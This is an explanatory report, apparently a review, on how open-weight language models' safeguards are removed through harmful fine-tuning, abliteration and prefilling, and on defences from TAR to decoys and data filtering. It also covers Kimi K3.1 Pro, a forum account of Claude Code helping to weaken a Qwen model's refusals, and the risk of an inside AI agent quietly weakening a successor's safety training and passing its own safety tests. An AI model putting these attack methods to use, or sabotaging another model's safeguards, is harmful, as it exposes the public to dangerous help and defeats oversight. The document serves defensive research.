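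This loss of ability makes TAR's improvement hard to interpret. The 10% limit is relative to each model's own starting point, so an attack on TAR counted as a success if the model kept an MMLU-Pro score of about 0.16. Such a model would be of little use to an attacker or anyone else, and the undefended Llama 3 is freely available. The lower StrongREJECT score may also partly reflect a weaker model's less convincing answers rather than more frequent refusals.

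Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three 8-billion-parameter models, using the original papers' recommended settings. On the Llama models, two of the defences cut the MMLU-Pro score to between 0.07 and 0.09, and harmful fine-tuning still raised the average StrongREJECT score to at least 0.70. With four others, the average StrongREJECT score after harmful fine-tuning was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on two of the three models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

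### Tuned defences under weaker attacks

A fair test should give the defender a chance to tune the settings too. Hossain and colleagues did this for a variant of TAR and for Booster, another defence that anticipates harmful fine-tuning. They tuned both against a deliberately weakened attack, in which fine-tuning lasted at most 64 steps and only 2% of the data were harmful.

Tuning helped considerably against that attack in some cases. Tuning Booster cut the StrongREJECT score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama 3 8B. Tuning the TAR variant cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama 3. Tuning also reduced the loss of general ability in five of six cases. For example, with Booster on the chat version of Llama 3, the MMLU-Pro score dropped by 0.08 instead of 0.14.

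Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences still scored at least 0.82. The gains therefore don't help against someone who holds the weights and can train on whatever they like. They could matter when someone other than an attacker limits how strong the fine-tuning can be. This happens when screening on a developer's fine-tuning service forces an attacker to hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, or when an honest user's data contain some harmful material by mistake.

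Most of the models in TamperBench had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In a few preliminary runs on larger undefended models, harmful LoRA fine-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. These runs suggest that size alone doesn't protect a model, but they don't show how the defences would work on larger models. Applying TAR to models that large would also take a lot of computing power. It already needed eight data-centre GPUs for an 8-billion-parameter model, and Tamirisa and colleagues name its computing requirements as an obstacle to scaling it up.

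### Why a wider search gets through

A defence like TAR and its attacker are solving different problems:

defender: choose *θ* to minimise the average harm over the simulated attacks

attacker: choose the attack that maximises harm, given *θ*

The developer trains the model to resist a small set of attacks on average, but an attacker needs only one success from a much larger set. An attacker can vary the training data, its order, the step size, the batch size, the training algorithm and which weights to change. Just five options for each of these six choices give 15,625 combinations, more than the developer can simulate. In TamperBench, 40 attempts per attack were enough to defeat every defence tested.

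One of TAR's experiments shows how much its resistance depends on which attacks the developer thinks to simulate in training. An early version failed against attackers who fine-tuned first on harmless text and then on hazardous text. Two such attacks brought the average biosecurity score to 58.7% when training had not simulated that sequence, and to 29.7% when it had. Adding the sequence also lowered the average over the other 24 attacks by about 8 points, so the added resistance extended somewhat to other attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against more varied attacks could produce broader resistance, since existing defences each simulate only a narrow class.

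Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attacks between 8 and 64 steps, and training with longer ones produced models that resisted real attacks for longer. A developer can therefore gain some resistance by using more compute. But the developer has to run tens of thousands of simulated steps before release, and the attacker may need only a few hundred afterwards. The attacker can also study the released weights for as long as they like, while the developer can't improve copies already downloaded.

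Simulating more attacks during training may not solve the problem if the knowledge stays in the weights. TAR seems to have made the usual fine-tuning attack unstable, and the gentler start, LoRA and harmless data all avoided that instability. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that training after pretraining can never make some knowledge completely unrecoverable. An attacker could not recover material that the model had never learned.

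A capable attacker model could be particularly good at finding such routes. Qi and colleagues found the gentler start by examining a failed attack, noticing a jump in the loss and working out a probable cause. Search software can find the same change only if someone has included the right setting, whereas an agent like the one in *Claudini* can read the results and rewrite the attack. Neither Qi and colleagues nor Hossain and colleagues used an AI agent as the attacker, so their results show what skilled people and automatic tuning can do. TAR and RepNoise were designed for an attacker who only fine-tunes, and their developers did not test them against direct weight edits such as abliteration.

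## Training refusal to withstand weight editing

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and a related defence called SEAM against abliteration and prefilling, neither of which involves any training. SEAM aims to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model, by shaping the weights so that changes that make harmful answers more likely also make the model worse at ordinary text.

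### Fine-tuning defences under abliteration and prefilling

Kuo and colleagues protected Llama 3.1 8B with each defence, then abliterated one layer at a time at three strengths. This produced 96 edited versions of each protected model, and they counted an attack as successful on a request if any of the 96 gave a harmful answer. For prefilling, they began every response with the same agreeable opening. The table gives attack success rates.

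| Test set | Defence | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

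Kuo and colleagues summarise their results, which include smaller models, as a rise in the share of requests answered from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Both ends of that range come from abliteration. Prefilling added at most nine points on the protected 8-billion-parameter models, though it raised a small Qwen model with SEAM from 1% to 34%. The "below 10%" figure also excludes TAR on HarmBench, where the model answered 29% of requests before any attack.

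Counting the best of 96 edits makes the attack look more effective than it otherwise would, since a single edit chosen at random succeeded on only 4% or 5% of requests against SEAM. But an attacker can test the edits on other requests first. The ten edits that did best in such a test had success rates of 70% on BeaverTails, 96% on AdvBench and 93% on HarmBench, almost as high as all 96.

TAR's lower figures are hard to trust. Its MMLU score was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the unprotected model, so some of its apparent safety may be due to lost ability. The paper gives two figures for abliteration of the TAR model on HarmBench, 33% in the main comparison and 77% in the analysis of attack budgets. On BeaverTails, the rate was 26% at first and 83% in a later test with a different judge.

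These failures occur because TAR and SEAM are trained to resist fine-tuning, in which someone adjusts the weights step by step to fit harmful examples. TAR keeps the training loss high during this process, and SEAM turns the gradient against the attacker. Abliteration uses neither a training loss nor a gradient, so neither mechanism applies. If a protected model still separates harmful from harmless requests along one direction, and its refusals still depend on that direction, subtracting it works much as it does on an ordinary model.

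### Practising refusal without the refusal direction

A developer can instead simulate the edit during training. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) did this with a method called ReFAT, described in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*. While the model reads a harmful request, the training program often subtracts the refusal direction from the model's activations, then trains it to refuse anyway, so the model has to learn to recognise harmful requests by other signs. Because the direction moves as the weights change, the program recalculates it every four training steps. Ordinary conversations in the training data help preserve the model's abilities.

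| Model | Success of ablation before ReFAT | After ReFAT | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 10.4% | 65.9 → 65.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 21.1% | 58.9 → 58.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 18.8% | 52.0 → 52.4 |

Training on the same refusals without the subtraction left Llama's rate at 50.8%, so Llama's improvement came from the subtraction. For Gemma, the extra refusals alone lowered the rate to 44.2%. With the direction erased, the ReFAT version of Llama often opened in a friendly, compliant tone but then declined, so its refusals no longer depended entirely on the first few words.

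Yu and colleagues tested only the kind of ablation that the model had been trained against. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) later reported a wider set of attacks on a released ReFAT version of Llama 3 8B. Standard ablation succeeded on 4.4% of requests, while Heretic's automated search succeeded on 85.3%, compared with 88.7% on the undefended model. Heretic is free, so an attacker who failed with standard ablation could have switched to it. The ReFAT model also answered only 60.4% of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, although Yu and colleagues had measured 97.6% on a similar test.

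Kuo and colleagues' own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), works more like TAR. It abliterates each layer in turn, finds the layer where the edit makes harmful answers most likely, and changes the original weights to make those answers less likely in the edited copy. A developer can apply it alone or on top of another defence.

| Model | Defence | Abliteration success without ART | With ART |
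|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 93% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 1B | SEAM | 80% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 1B | TAR | 76% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 99% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SEAM | 98% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TAR | 83% | 67% |

The reported reduction of "10%–20%" is in percentage points. Against abliteration, ART's reduction was 16 to 21 points when added to SEAM or TAR, and 34 to 44 points when used alone. In relative terms, the smallest of these drops, from 80% to 64%, is a fifth, and the largest, from 93% to 49%, is nearly half. ART alone raised Gemma's wrongful refusals of harmless requests from none to 11%, but adding ART to TAR lowered wrongful refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

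Kuo and colleagues recalculated the directions on each defended model but otherwise used the same kind of single-layer edit that ART simulates. Given what Heretic did to ReFAT, these figures probably overstate ART's protection against a more varied attack. ART alone also did not protect against fine-tuning, which succeeded on 76.8% of requests with ART and 76.6% without it. Combining TAR with ART did better, with fine-tuning succeeding on 43.0% of requests and abliteration on 67.0%, but an attacker can choose abliteration.

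### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that refusal is easy to find because models refuse in short stock phrases. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, declines, and then explains the ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three small models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary examples.

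| Model | Refusal after abliteration, original | Refusal after abliteration, defended | Defended model's MMLU, before → after abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4 → 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0 → 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6 → 54.4 |

The defence lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. The attack was reasonably thorough for its type. The researchers recalculated the direction on the defended model for every layer and several token positions, then kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. They did not try erasing several directions at once, or any other method aimed at the longer refusals.

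An AI judge counted refusals by labelling answers safe or unsafe, so an edited model that gave only the neutral overview and never declined could have scored as refusing. That would still be a useful result for a developer, but it would mean the edit had removed the refusal and the model still started its answers with harmless background.

Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the resistance to the distance between the model's average representations of harmful and harmless requests. Abliteration shrank this distance by 38% in the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 13% in the defended one. The Llama results fit this explanation less well, because after abliteration the distance was larger in the ordinary model (83), which refused 20.7% of requests, than in the defended model (61), which refused 92.7%. Distances in two differently trained models may not be comparable, but keeping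 the two averages far apart can't be the whole reason for the resistance.

### Hiding the direction

The remaining defences try to spoil the attacker's measurement. In Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, the developer replaces the refusal signal with a faint random one, an alias, and adjusts the later layers to read it. For a weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream, a refusal direction *r* and a small random vector *a*, the simplest version of the edit is

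*W′* = *W* + (*a* − *r*)*rᵀW*

The part with −*r* is abliteration, and the part with *a* adds the same information back in a less conspicuous form. Suppose the output is (4, 7), with *r* = (0.6, 0.8) and *a* = (0.05, −0.02). The output extends 8 along *r*, so the new output is (4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) + 8 × (0.05, −0.02) = (−0.4, 0.44). The difference that an attacker would look for has almost disappeared, but a later layer that uses *a* can still recover it.

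Truong measured the result with a refusal score, which is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. Abliteration reduced the score of undefended Llama 3 8B from 10.0 to 5.7, while the defended version ended at 7.8. For Gemma 2 9B, the undefended score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 and the defended one ended at −1.3, so the attack still partly worked. Llama lost 1.4 points on a school mathematics test, but Gemma dropped from 56.2% to 33.6%.

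The attack recalculated the direction after the defence was in place, but Truong tested no other attack and acknowledges that an iterative search might succeed. The defence also fails if the attacker can get the original weights, so it can protect only a model that has not already been released without it.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, go further and try to remove the difference that attackers measure. Their method trains the model to lower

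separability = (gap between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

along the direction between the averages. If harmful and harmless requests average 6 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the separability is 18. Cutting the gap to 1 lowers it to 0.5, and the two groups largely overlap. Other parts of the training keep the model refusing what it refused before, which forces refusal to depend on something other than that direction.

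Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences, including ReFAT, ART and refusal aliases, on eight models with up to 14 billion parameters. They attacked the models with four weight edits and prefilling, and scored each defence against the strongest setting that left the model coherent. INSEP had the best combined score for safety and answer quality, averaged over the eight models. This ranking doesn't show how often the attacks still worked, but the test was much harder than those used on earlier abliteration defences. Brugere and colleagues report that each of those had been tested against at most one attack of this family.

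### Planting a decoy

Muhamed and colleagues add a stronger false signal alongside the refusal signal, which they leave unchanged. Their method repurposes a few neurons that contribute little to the model. When a request activates the refusal direction, these neurons write a large signal at right angles to it.

Suppose refusal adds 3 to one number in the residual stream, and the decoy adds 30 to another. The attacker measures a difference of (3, 30), so the direction they calculate, about (0.1, 0.995), is almost entirely the decoy. The decoy also grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so its size varies from request to request. Simpler linear defences failed once the attacker recalculated the direction, with attack success rates of 68% to 92%.

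The method takes about two minutes on one GPU and kept the success rate of standard ablation below 10% in six model families. On Llama 3 8B, Muhamed and colleagues compared it with ReFAT and with two methods that train a model to change its internal representations of harmful content, Circuit Breakers and RepBend.

| Defence | Standard ablation | Heretic, best of 200 trials | Repeated re-estimation, worst case | Harmless look-alike requests answered |
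|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1% | 24.0% | 75% | 95.6% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

The decoys lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.3 points and its conversation score from 7.9 to 7.4 out of 10. The fall from 88.7% to 18% under Heretic is large, but Heretic did not check for decoys. The re-estimation column better indicates how the defence performs against an attacker who knows about it. This attacker erases a direction, measures what difference remains, erases that too, and continues for up to eight rounds. The defence failed on 65% of requests under this attack, even in a version that used eight groups of decoys to make the attack harder. The attack also damaged the model, lowering its conversation score to 5.8.

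Muhamed and colleagues also tried to find the altered neurons and switch them off. This recovered only part of the harmful behaviour, because the search relied on the same corrupted estimate. Erasing sixteen directions at once succeeded on 39% of requests against a single group of decoys, compared with 4% for erasing one direction. Using more groups helps against attacks that erase many directions but makes each decoy weaker, so going from one group to four raised the success of a single-direction edit from 10% to 27%.

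### Edits that estimate no direction

All these attackers had to estimate directions, but Heretic's ARA method does not. Young warns that defences built around direction estimates may be less useful against such edits. ARA reduces the differences between a model's outputs for harmful and harmless requests, so it should tend to remove a decoy and the refusal signal together. An alias is also such a difference, though a smaller one, so ARA may reduce it too.

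None of these studies tested that prediction. Young ran ARA only on ordinary releases, Muhamed and colleagues used a version of Heretic that searches for directions, and Brugere and colleagues do not list ARA among their attacks. The closest evidence is their report that erasing several directions, each fitted to a different cluster of harmful requests, broke the Circuit Breakers defense when erasing a single direction had not. This method makes a broader edit, but it still estimates directions.

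Fine-tuning doesn't involve estimating a refusal direction either, and both Muhamed and colleagues and Brugere and colleagues exclude it from their tests. An attacker with a few dollars to spend on compute has no reason to avoid it. The decoy neurons might survive fine-tuning unchanged and still provide no protection, because the attacker would be training the model to comply and wouldn't need to find the refusal direction.

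Young also describes a defence by Mark Russinovich that trains the model so that, if someone removes its refusals, most of its answers to hazardous requests will be convincing but false. This defence depends on the attacker being unable to check the answers, rather than on misleading an estimate. A more capable attacker model would be better at checking the answers.

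## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training: Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro

All the defences described so far leave dangerous knowledge in the model and are meant to keep an attacker from using it. A developer can instead remove the relevant text from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Fine-tuning, abliteration or a jailbreak could still get such a model to answer, but its answers would contain little dangerous information.

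### Unlearning and relearning

With unlearning, the developer instead trains a model on everything, then trains the finished model to lose a subject. TAR's biosecurity version was an attempt at this, but fine-tuning it on harmless text brought back most of what it had seemed to forget. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation by Jain and colleagues, who found in 2023 that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little more fine-tuning can then revive those abilities.

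O'Brien and colleagues saw the same thing with circuit breaking, which had been the best defence of this type in earlier tests. Circuit breaking adds small matrices to the model and trains them so that the model's activations for hazardous text are at right angles to the original ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the protected model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it quickly lost the protection. As with TAR, the knowledge had evidently stayed in the weights.

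Deep Ignorance gave the same WikiText training to models that had never seen the hazardous material, and those models' scores on hazardous topics didn't change. So an attacker can reverse unlearning with almost any text, but has to find the missing material to undo filtering.

### How the filter worked

The researchers, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, built a filter for text relevant to biological weapons. It has two stages:

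1. A program looks for words from a list of key terms, such as "pathogen". A language model had drawn up the list from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology. A document with fewer than two of the terms goes straight into the training data, and about 91% of documents pass this way.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain hazardous content. Documents above a set threshold are left out.

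The keyword search takes little computation because it only compares words. The classifier takes more per document, but it processes fewer than a tenth of them and can keep harmless ones in the training data, such as a hospital leaflet that contains two listed terms. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 data-centre GPUs, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

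O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens were annealing, a closing stage with more instructional and specialist text. They compared a model trained on unfiltered data with two filtered ones:

| Version | Documents removed in the main stage | Documents removed in annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 8.42% (keywords only) | 9.36% (keywords only) |
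| Weak filter | 8.42% (keywords only) | 4.96% (keywords and classifier) |

For most of the training, the crude keyword search alone filtered both models' data, and it discards a lot of ordinary biology and medicine. The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. Even so, they found no loss of ability outside biology on tests of 53 academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. TAR, by contrast, had lowered its model's general knowledge.

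O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice test on which TAR was also scored. They found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, so a model that knows no biology can score well above the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which the model rated each answer separately and could not compare the options.

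### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The main attack fine-tuned each model on two passes through the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the keywords, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models kept low scores on hazardous biology throughout, and O'Brien and colleagues put their resistance at more than ten times that of the best defences added after training. They also found that their attack used more steps and more distinct examples than those in any of the ten or so earlier papers they compared it with.

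This is compatible with the finding that most defences hold for several hundred steps at best. Those defences were added to models that already had the knowledge, so a little training was enough to bring it out again. Fine-tuning a filtered model has to teach it the subject, which takes far more text. This attack still used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining.

The 10,000-step result still needs an outside test, because earlier defences often did worse once other researchers attacked them. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own models. They describe their results as a lower bound on what an attacker could extract, and they have released the models so that others can try. One of their attacks, which altered the models' activations as they ran, did better than the rest. It raised scores on the multiple-choice questions but not on the harder version. They suspect that it taught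 the models tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, though they didn't confirm this.

Even a 10,000-step attack is cheap. It took 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $70 at $2 per GPU-hour. Good training data may be harder to get. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to develop, so O'Brien and colleagues guess that a comparable collection could require tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. WMDP's documents are also a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material, which would probably be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of that material an attacker would need.

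### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

A model can use information it has never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the filtered models those questions with and without the abstract. The models answered well when they could read the abstract. Filtering therefore offers little protection if the attacker, or a search tool attached to the model, can find the right document.

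Circuit breaking, by contrast, made models bad at answering these questions even when the prompt contained the answer, so the two defences work well together. But the defences failed in every model, including those with both, when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on how much the model adds to what the document already says. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool could also search for themselves. That is a fair point when an abstract answers the question in one line, but it is less reassuring when a stronger model can combine dozens of papers and explain them to a beginner. Their test didn't cover that case.

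Deep Ignorance also tried filling the gap left by filtering with false information, using scientific documents that Claude had rewritten to be wrong. This slightly slowed relearning under attack, but it often raised the models' test scores, possibly because any text that sounded like biology helped them guess. The paper found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

### Facts, skills and willingness

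Filtering seems to suit precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it has worked much less well on general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic or harmful text from pretraining data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can pick up a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests from almost any text, and may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise it, whereas it has to learn a technical protocol from specific sources. This explanation fits the results so far, but it is a hypothesis.

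Filtering has had mixed results even at keeping knowledge out of a model. Casper and colleagues cite work in which filtering whole areas of science left lasting gaps in a model's knowledge, while filtering narrower scientific topics did not. They also report that OpenAI found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely say how much they removed, so it is hard to tell why some attempts fail. A larger model may also need a more thorough filter, if it can learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses. And a developer may not discover that a filter was badly designed until an expensive training run is over.

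Skills such as programming are even harder to filter out. People who look for security flaws in software read code, work out what it does and test unusual inputs. Programmers do much the same to fix bugs, so a developer can't remove all the text that teaches this without ruining the model's ability to program. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open problem for filtering.

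### What a capable AI could restore

Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Casper and colleagues report a test in which an AI agent tried to restore filtered knowledge. What follows is inference from their results and from what research agents have done elsewhere.

The easiest job for an agent would be to find published papers and pass them to the filtered model. This requires no training or access to the weights. Preparing training data would be harder, but an agent could save the most money there, because most of the attack's estimated cost is expert time. An agent that can read thousands of papers could do some of the selecting and sorting that experts did for WMDP. A defence that relies on expensive data should therefore weaken as AI gets better at research.

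Such an agent could also think it had restored the knowledge when it had only improved the model's guessing. This might happen if it judged its progress by multiple-choice questions, since deliberately false biology text raised test scores. It would need some way to check facts, which for laboratory work can mean doing the experiment. It also couldn't supply practical know-how that nobody has written down.

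If the agent already knows the dangerous material and is willing to share it, the attacker can ask it directly and has no reason to restore that knowledge to a weaker model. Restoring it makes sense mainly when the agent will collect papers but refuses to explain them, when the agent's own training left the subject out, or when the attacker wants a private model that nobody can monitor.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: filtering out hacking

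In October 2026 Moonshot AI applied filtering to a skill, in a model more than 400 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the company posted the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November.

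Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the data for mid-training (the same kind of late stage as annealing) and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed the material from both and kept the general programming tasks. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

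Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model gets the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The scores for K3 and a rival open model come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

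| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without filtering, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3. Filtering prevented 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain presumably came from the model programming better and working independently for longer, abilities Moonshot wanted to keep. Developers seldom publish results with and without filtering, so the comparison is valuable, but the effect is small.

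An attacker could also make up much of the difference by trying more often. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model's score of 81.0% in three attempts would mean about 43% per attempt, compared with 54% for the unfiltered model. Five attempts with the released model would then succeed at least once about 94% of the time, more than the unfiltered model managed in three. Extra attempts would help less than this because some tasks are much harder than others, but the 9.5-point gap is small enough that the number of attempts could matter more than the filter.

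Apparently no one has published a test of whether fine-tuning would restore the missing 9.5 points, but it seems likely that it could. Moonshot's account mentions filtering only in the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro probably still has whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining. Its programming ability is also intact. However, training a model with trillions of parameters takes far more hardware than training one with 6.9 billion, and an attacker would need suitable practice tasks. Many attackers wouldn't bother, since K3.1 Pro can already do 81% of the tasks tested.

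### FAR.AI's test of refusal

The filter was meant to limit what K3.1 Pro can do, while its safety training was meant to make it refuse harmful requests. Days after the weights came out, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) published FAR.AI's test of the safety training in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. When they asked the model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, it complied with 0.3% of the requests. When they prefilled its replies with the same short opening every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%.

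The 99.4% is a maximum, but FAR.AI found the method worked in every area it tested. In its *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, FAR.AI notes that people with little skill can reuse a fixed text like this at scale.

In an evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency, British and American government testers found that the earlier K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Its limited ability was better protection than its safeguards. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3.1 Pro is much better at exploits by Moonshot's own measure, so its users' safety depends more on refusals that a few lines of text can remove.

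A rough calculation shows how the two protections combine. The chance that an attacker gets working help is

P(working help) = P(model complies) × P(model succeeds | it complies)

Taking the first factor from FAR.AI's test and the second from Moonshot's gives:

| | Security material kept (90.5%) | As released (81.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request (0.3%) | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| After prefilling (99.4%) | 90.0% | 80.5% |

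The table gives a sense of scale, but its figures aren't real success rates. The tests used different tasks, the unfiltered version may not refuse equally often, and a model that works on an exploit for hours has more chances to stop than one that answers a single question. In the table, prefilling multiplies the risk by more than 300, while filtering reduces it by about a tenth.

It also shows why neither test can replace the other. Anyone who only sent direct requests would see almost no difference between the two versions, because refusals would hide the filter's effect. The models in *Deep Ignorance* had no safety training, so a test that counted only refusals would rate them as completely unsafe, although they had very little dangerous knowledge.

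To find out what a filter has achieved, testers therefore have to remove the model's refusals, measure what it can do, and measure it again after fine-tuning on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues could skip the first step because their models had no refusals. The 81.0% for K3.1 Pro comes from the second step only, and only for hacking. Moonshot's reported filtering did not cover chemistry or biology, so refusal may be the only protection built into the model in those areas.

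## Who can modify which model, and what that means for deployment

A defence works by denying attackers something they need, which varies by attacker. Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can get past its refusals with a few lines of text, but needs a lot of hardware to run its 2.8 trillion parameters. An AI agent that trains models inside a company has the weights and the hardware, but people may have to approve its work before release.

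### Four attackers and what each one lacks

| Attacker | Access | What the attacker may lack | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with an AI helper | Downloaded weights | Hardware for very large models; data on subjects the model never learned | Leave dangerous knowledge out of training, or don't release the weights |
| A customer of a fine-tuning service | Uploads examples and uses the result | Training data that get past the developer's checks | Audit the whole job and filter the answers |
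| An agent that prompts a deployed model | Prompts and replies | Enough tries before the developer notices | Filter requests and answers, and close suspicious accounts |
| An agent that trains models inside a developer | Can change weights, data and training code | Permission to release the changed model | Require separate approval and test every new version |

How much a more capable AI matters depends on the attacker's access to the model. It mainly gives skill to an attacker who has downloaded the weights, and for small models, free tools like Heretic already provide most of what that attacker needs. On a fine-tuning service, the customer can use a capable AI to hide harmful data, but the developer can use one to audit the job. An agent that can only send prompts benefits from being more capable than its target, though on the capability-gap curve even an equally capable attacker gets harmful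 answers to about 31% of requests.

An AI agent working inside a developer has all the technical resources it needs to modify a model. Changing weights is its job, so weakening a successor's safety training, by accident or on purpose, can look like ordinary work. If the agent also ran the safety tests, people might not find out before release.

### Agents that train other models

The most direct test would be to give an AI agent the weights of a safety-trained model and ask it to remove the safeguards, without telling it how. There seems to be no published experiment like this. The agent in *Claudini* designed attacks on a model's input, and the AI judge in *GRP-Obliteration* only scored answers within a procedure that people had written.

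Ayyub reports in a forum post that Claude Code readily helped to weaken the refusals of an open Qwen model, on the thin excuse that the work was research, and refined its attempts. One user's account does not establish how often an agent would agree or succeed, and in this case a person was directing the work.

The engineering side of the task is easier to assess. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do post-training by themselves. Each agent got a small base model, a benchmark to improve on, one data-centre GPU and ten hours. It could search the web, but had to find its own training data and write its own code. The tests covered four base models with up to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming and health advice.

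In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 began training a model on 203,178 programming examples and ran out of time. It cut the set to 20,000, fixed a problem with a missing file that stopped the trained model from loading, and then trained on 30,000 examples. The model's score on a programming test rose from 0% to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in agent fees.

Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) describes a team of agents based on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One agent chooses promising methods from a library of more than 300 papers. The others change one part of the training at a time, so they can tell which changes helped.

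| Who did the post-training | Weighted average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| GLM-5.2 working alone | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.0% |
| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

The best agent in March had closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions, and TrainExplorer closed 72% of it. These figures overstate how close agents are to replacing a post-training team, because the agents trained a separate model for each benchmark, while a developer's model has to handle every kind of task. Some of the early gains were also modest, since base models given a few worked examples in the prompt scored 18.1%, 5 points less than the best agent in March.

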